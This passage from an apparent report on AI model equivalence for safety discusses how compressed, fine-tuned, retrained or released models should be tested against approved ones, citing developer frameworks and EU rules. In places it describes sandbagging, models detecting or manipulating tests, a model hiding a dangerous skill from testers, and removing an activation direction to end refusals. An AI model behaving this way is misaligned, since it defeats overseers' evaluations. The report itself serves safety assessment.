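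A verifier can compare two networks by treating them as one system that receives a single input and returns both outputs. It then searches for an input on which the outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance. But each ReLU can be active or inactive, so the number of combinations can double with every neuron. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but the search still becomes impractical in large networks.

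*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the upper limit for software verifiers. These tools check the program that runs the network, including its rounding errors, so the limit may not apply to verifiers that assume exact arithmetic. The limit is also for proving properties of a single network. It is probably lower for proving that two networks with different weights are equivalent, because the proof would involve the neurons of both.

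Equivalence checks on large language models address the easier problem of whether two programs correctly implement the same model. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes systems that rewrite one program's calculations step by step, using rules that preserve the result, until they match the other's. Another system, TrainVerify, is designed to scale to frontier models and checks whether training split across many processors performs the intended calculation. Such proofs can rule out an error when a developer moves a model to new software. They don't show that a compressed or fine-tuned copy is equivalent to the original, because its weights have changed.

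Even a proof that two networks give equal outputs on every input would not rule out latent differences, as the two-weight networks show.

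## When two models may be treated as equivalent for safety

Whether a latent difference between two models matters for safety depends on what people can do to them. A difference that only further training would bring out is harmless if nobody can change the weights, but it could make one model much more dangerous than the other if anyone can download and retrain them.

### Equivalence relative to permitted operations

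Suppose a developer has approved model A and wants to use model B in its place. Let R(M) be the rate at which a model M produces some harmful outcome in a fixed set of tests. B is an acceptable substitute if

R(o(B)) − R(o(A)) < m for every permitted operation o.

Here o(A) is model A after the operation, and m is the equivalence margin. The permitted operations always include leaving the model unchanged, and might also include compression or a certain kind of fine-tuning. The condition is one-sided (statisticians call this non-inferiority) because a substitute that does less harm is acceptable.

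Permitting more operations makes the condition for equivalence harder to meet. An approval that allows for fine-tuning also covers a model that nobody fine-tunes, but an approval without that allowance doesn't cover a fine-tuned model. For example, the balanced and lopsided two-weight networks are interchangeable if people may only run them or quantize them with a separate scale for each layer, but not if people may round the weights to multiples of 0.25 or take a gradient step at a learning rate of 0.005.

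An attacker who can choose the operation will choose the most harmful one for each model, so the developer should compare the worst outcome for B with the worst outcome for A, even if different operations produce them. The balanced and lopsided networks are nearly the same for an attacker with time to try many learning rates.

### A fixed model behind an interface

In the simplest case, users can reach the model only through a website or a programming interface, and the developer wants to replace it with one trained from a different seed. All harm then passes through the outputs, including any commands the model sends to other software, so the developer needs to compare outputs. Both models should receive the same requests, with the same tools, settings and filters. The requests should include attacks and also long prompts with worked examples, because a model can learn a task from such prompts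 without any change to its weights.

Sharpness, weight noise, loss barriers and relearning curves are irrelevant here because they all concern changes to the weights. A low CKA score is no reason to reject the new model either. But the internals matter if a safety monitor reads the model's activations instead of its text, because a monitor built for the old model may fail on the new one. Running the monitor on the new model is a better test of this than a similarity score.

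The tests may still miss rare inputs, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The comparison also assumes that the weights stay private. A theft would put the models in the same position as models with released weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers whose models could help create new biological weapons guard against misuse of stolen or modified weights, as well as misuse through their products.

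### The same model after compression

Compression happens once, before the service starts, and the compressed copy is then a fixed model like any other. The developer therefore needs to run the same output tests on the exact file that will go into service. Equal average scores are not enough, because changes in individual answers can cancel out. The developer should also look at the requests on which the two models disagree, especially those that only the original refuses.

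Noise sweeps and curvature can help a developer choose how far to compress, but they add little once the compressed copy exists and can be tested directly. Relearning curves are irrelevant if nobody can train the copy. Average activation differences are worth computing, because a large difference on a subject is a reason to write more test requests about it.

A rounded copy raises two doubts beyond those that apply to any fixed model. Rounding may have damaged behavior that appears only in unusual contexts, such as a refusal late in a long conversation. Comparing the copy with the original also carries over any mistake made in approving the original. For example, a faithful copy of a model that concealed a dangerous skill from its testers will also conceal that skill.

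### A model that customers may fine-tune

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data without giving them the weights. In that case, matching outputs are not enough to treat two models as equivalent, as the oracle-matching experiment showed. The developer also needs to fine-tune both models within the limits of the service and compare their loss curves on the skills of most concern. These tests should include harmless data, since a model may lose some of its refusals when a customer teaches it something unrelated.

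If customers can't change the service's learning rate, the test should use that rate. Otherwise, it should use each model's best rate among those the service permits. Loss barriers between the two models are irrelevant, because no customer can mix their weights. Sharpness is at most a hint about whether the models are equivalent.

No developer can test every dataset that customers might upload, and with thousands of customers, someone may upload a harmful one by accident. The developer can reduce this uncertainty by screening the data and testing each fine-tuned copy before serving it. Each copy is then a fixed model, and the uncertainties about fixed models still apply.

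### Released weights

Once the weights are public, people can fine-tune the model at any learning rate, compress it, merge it with another model or edit its activations. Filters and monitors on the developer's servers don't cover copies run elsewhere. Refusal rates become nearly irrelevant, because removing one direction from the activations ended almost all refusals in five models tested by He and colleagues.

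The developer has to compare how much harmful skill a determined person could get out of each model for a given amount of money and data. The comparison requires strong attacks that use several kinds of data and many learning rates. A difference in relearning speed matters only if it is large compared with an attacker's budget. If one model regains a dangerous skill after 100 steps and the other after 300, both are dangerous to release.

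The remaining doubt is greatest when the weights are released, because the developer can't withdraw them when someone invents a better attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for fine-tuning during capability tests if the weights will be released, and treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### A model its developer will train further

A developer often has to choose which of two checkpoints to train further, or decide whether the approval of a checkpoint extends to its successor. The developer knows the planned data and learning rates, so the most relevant measurement is a short run of the planned training from each checkpoint. L-STATE and the relative version of critical sharpness may help with the choice, though neither has been tried on training as long as a developer's main runs.

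Matching outputs from two checkpoints are weak evidence that the models will still match after further training. That training can add skills that neither checkpoint had, so no measurement of a checkpoint can replace testing the finished model. The developer can pause training at intervals to test again, which limits the uncertainty to what happens between tests.

A model can also cause harm during training if it can act outside its test environment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* therefore argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. The decision to continue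 then depends less on predictions about the next version.

### How much should outputs count?

There is a strong argument that thorough behavioral testing is enough for a fixed deployment. If two models produced the same outputs for every input they will ever receive, their internal differences could not affect anyone. The capability rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework come close to this position, since they rest mainly on tests, supplemented by expert judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, reads the framework as also accepting behavioral tests, or even the behavior of past models, as sufficient evidence that a model is aligned (that it reliably acts as its developers intend), and objects that such evidence is too weak.

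The best objection to relying on test results is that test inputs may differ from real ones in ways the model can detect. OpenAI's framework calls this problem sandbagging and defines it as responding to evaluations in a way that significantly differs from performance under real conditions. Developers can partly answer the objection by testing on requests sampled from real use and by monitoring the model after release. This works for common behavior but not for an action the model would take only in a rare, high-stakes situation, because developers may first see that action when it causes a disaster.

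This gap is the main reason to want evidence from inside the model. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Once AI can automate much of AI research, Anthropic plans to run alignment assessments that include mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers, as well as attacks by human and automated testers. A theorem by He and colleagues gives general support for looking inside the model, because it shows that no number of output tests can establish some facts about a network's internals.

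But internal measurements also cover only a limited set of cases. Activation methods can miss a feature that responds to a secret trigger. Goel and colleagues' describing adapters don't need the trigger, but they failed on an unfamiliar kind of change. Internal measurements can therefore reveal a problem that output tests missed, but finding no problem is weak evidence that none exists.

A more skeptical position is that no current internal measure is reliable enough to decide whether a model is safe. The main evidence for this is that the measures perform inconsistently. The best similarity measure in the *ReSi* benchmark changed with the type of data, and the success of model diffing depended on how a behavior had been trained into the model.

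Clearing a model requires stronger evidence than raising an alarm. An alarm only has to be right often enough to justify further tests. To clear a model, a developer needs to know how often the measure misses a real problem of the relevant kind, and that rate is unknown for current internal measures. This standard may also rule out using output tests to clear a model, since nobody has validated them for concealed behavior, but developers can still use them to raise an alarm.

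The skeptical position seems right about clearing models, but only for measurements that stand in for something else, such as CKA as a sign of similar behavior or sharpness as a sign of future forgetting. Fine-tuning a model as customers will, or compressing it as the developer plans to, directly measures the outcome that the decision is about, though these tests can still miss cases.

All of this evidence concerns differences that arise by accident. It does not cover deliberate differences, which someone could hide by building a model to pass a chosen set of checks.

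### What developers require after a change

OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. Letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights can require a new assessment even if OpenAI hasn't changed the weights. In this respect, safety under the framework already depends on what people are allowed to do with the model.

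OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High capability as a level that significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. If OpenAI has found a model to be below that level, distilled, fine-tuned or quantized versions of that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that their capability has risen significantly.

This makes sense for quantization, which seldom makes a model more capable. It is less convincing for fine-tuning, which is often meant to add a skill. The reasoning also doesn't apply to models above the High level, because their safety depends partly on refusals and other safeguards, which compression could weaken while leaving the dangerous skill intact. The rules may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another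 version of the framework.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses dangerous capabilities before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another full assessment if it meets two conditions:

- It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
- The company believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

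To check the first condition, Google DeepMind examines various checkpoints after completing a round of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant. It considers where the model came from, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run short versions of its danger tests.

Both conditions depend on a rise in capability, so a version that was no more capable but refused fewer dangerous requests would not trigger a full assessment under this rule. The framework does separately provide for testing safeguards. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also criticized the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

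Anthropic reports on the risks of its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already publicly analyzed. A model in internal use gets a separate analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analyzed. The policy does not define "significantly" numerically.

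The policy also allows evidence about one model to support conclusions about another. Anthropic expects to analyze similar models together, provided it justifies the grouping. OpenAI likewise expects most deployments to need few additional safeguards and little additional stress-testing of safeguards. Neither company specifies how similar two models must be for evidence about one to apply to the other.

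### The European rules

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission notes that the code's safety and security chapter matters only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk, meaning the possibility of severe, large-scale harm.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies these rules. After a systemic risk assessment, OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. Further post-training, new uses or a serious incident could do this. For its most capable models, OpenAI also considers every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially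 changed, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

"Similarly safe" is the closest thing in these rules to a formal standard of equivalence. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer shows that a model is similarly safe to one that already complies by pointing to comparable benchmark performance and similar characteristics, such as architecture. Showing this can exempt the model from evaluation by independent outsiders. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that it can also remove the duty to publish a summary of the safety report.

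The standard is rightly one-sided, but it relies on comparable benchmark scores, which are the weakest form of behavioral similarity. The two student models in the oracle-matching experiment would probably have met it, although they relearned at very different speeds. A developer could meet the standard more convincingly by stating a margin, reporting disagreements on individual questions and testing the operations users will be allowed to perform.

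Frontier AI laws also use training compute thresholds, as OpenAI mentions in its governance framework. Compute may be a sensible way to decide which models a law should cover, but it is a poor measure of how much a modification has changed a model. Quantization can require no training, and restoring a removed skill can require very little.

None of these rules on changed models requires measuring curvature, loss barriers or similarity scores, or running noise sweeps. The nearest equivalents are OpenAI's fine-tuning of a model before releasing its weights and Anthropic's planned use of interpretability. OpenAI's test estimates what one model can do and does not compare two. Anthropic's policy does not specify which internal measure to use or what result would count as a failure.

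### A worked decision for a compressed copy

Suppose a developer has approved a model for use behind an interface and wants to serve a 4-bit copy of it with the same tools and filters. Customers can't fine-tune either model. The developer would test the claim that the copy is not meaningfully more harmful than the original in this service.

The margin should be based on what the developer accepted when approving the original model. In this hypothetical case, the original complies with 2% of the harmful requests in a test set, and the developer approved it on the basis that up to 3% would be acceptable given the filters, so the margin is one percentage point. If the developer later replaces the copy with another, the new copy should also be compared with the original. Otherwise, five replacements, each just under one point worse than the last, could raise the compliance rate by almost five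 points.

The developer writes down the following tests and limits before running anything:

| Question | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the copy comply with more harmful requests? | 5,000 independent requests, given to both models | The 95% upper bound on the increase is below 1 point |
| Does it give severely harmful answers that the original doesn't? | 30,000 requests sampled from real use | None |
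| Does it have more dangerous knowledge? | 1,855 questions, with refusals suppressed in both models | The 95% upper bound on the increase is below 2 points |
| Is it easier to attack? | Equal time for the same testers on each model | No kind of attack works only on the copy |

For the first test, suppose the models disagree on 100 of the 5,000 requests. If the copy alone complied with 66 of these and the original alone complied with the other 34, the increase is 0.64 percentage points and its upper bound is 0.97, so the copy passes. If the split is 67 to 33, the upper bound is 1.01 and the copy fails. With this many requests and this rate of disagreement, a copy that is truly half a percentage point worse has about an 80% chance of passing.

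In the second test, a result of zero gives an upper bound of one in 10,000. This bound covers only ordinary requests, so the plan also includes attacks. The testers must develop some of these attacks on the copy itself, because compression may have created weaknesses that the original lacks.

The third test is one-sided and uses Singh's sample size for models that disagree on 12% of questions. With that sample size, two such models have an 80% chance of passing if they are equally accurate.

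The copy has to pass all four tests, so the developer doesn't need a stricter error rate for each one. But sound copies will fail more often. If a sound copy has an 80% chance of passing each of the first three tests, and the results are independent, it will pass all three only about half the time. The developer can remedy this by using larger samples. Repeating a failed test until the copy passes would defeat the test's purpose.

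Several controls show whether the results can be trusted:

- The original answers the 5,000 requests twice. If its answers change between compliance and refusal on 1.5% of them, chance explains most of a 2% disagreement with the copy.
- The developer fine-tunes another copy until it complies with harmful requests two points more often than the original. The first test should reject it.
- People check a sample of the automated grades without knowing which model wrote each answer, and nobody changes the scoring rule after seeing the results.
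- The developer compresses the model again with different sample texts. If the new copies behave differently from the first, each needs its own tests.

The developer also computes the average activation differences on ordinary and harmful requests. If they clearly signal a dangerous subject, the developer tests more requests on that subject. A weak signal doesn't count in the copy's favor. The developer doesn't use sharpness, loss barriers or relearning curves in this decision.

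The claim of equivalence would fail if a bound exceeded its margin or if the copy gave even one confirmed severe answer that the original does not. One such answer in 30,000 requests raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, which is over the limit. If the copy gives such an answer in real use after release, the developer should switch the service back to the original model while investigating. Both models would lose their approval if evidence showed that the original was never safe enough. The copy would also need a new decision, with fine-tuning tests, before customers could train it or the developer released its weights.
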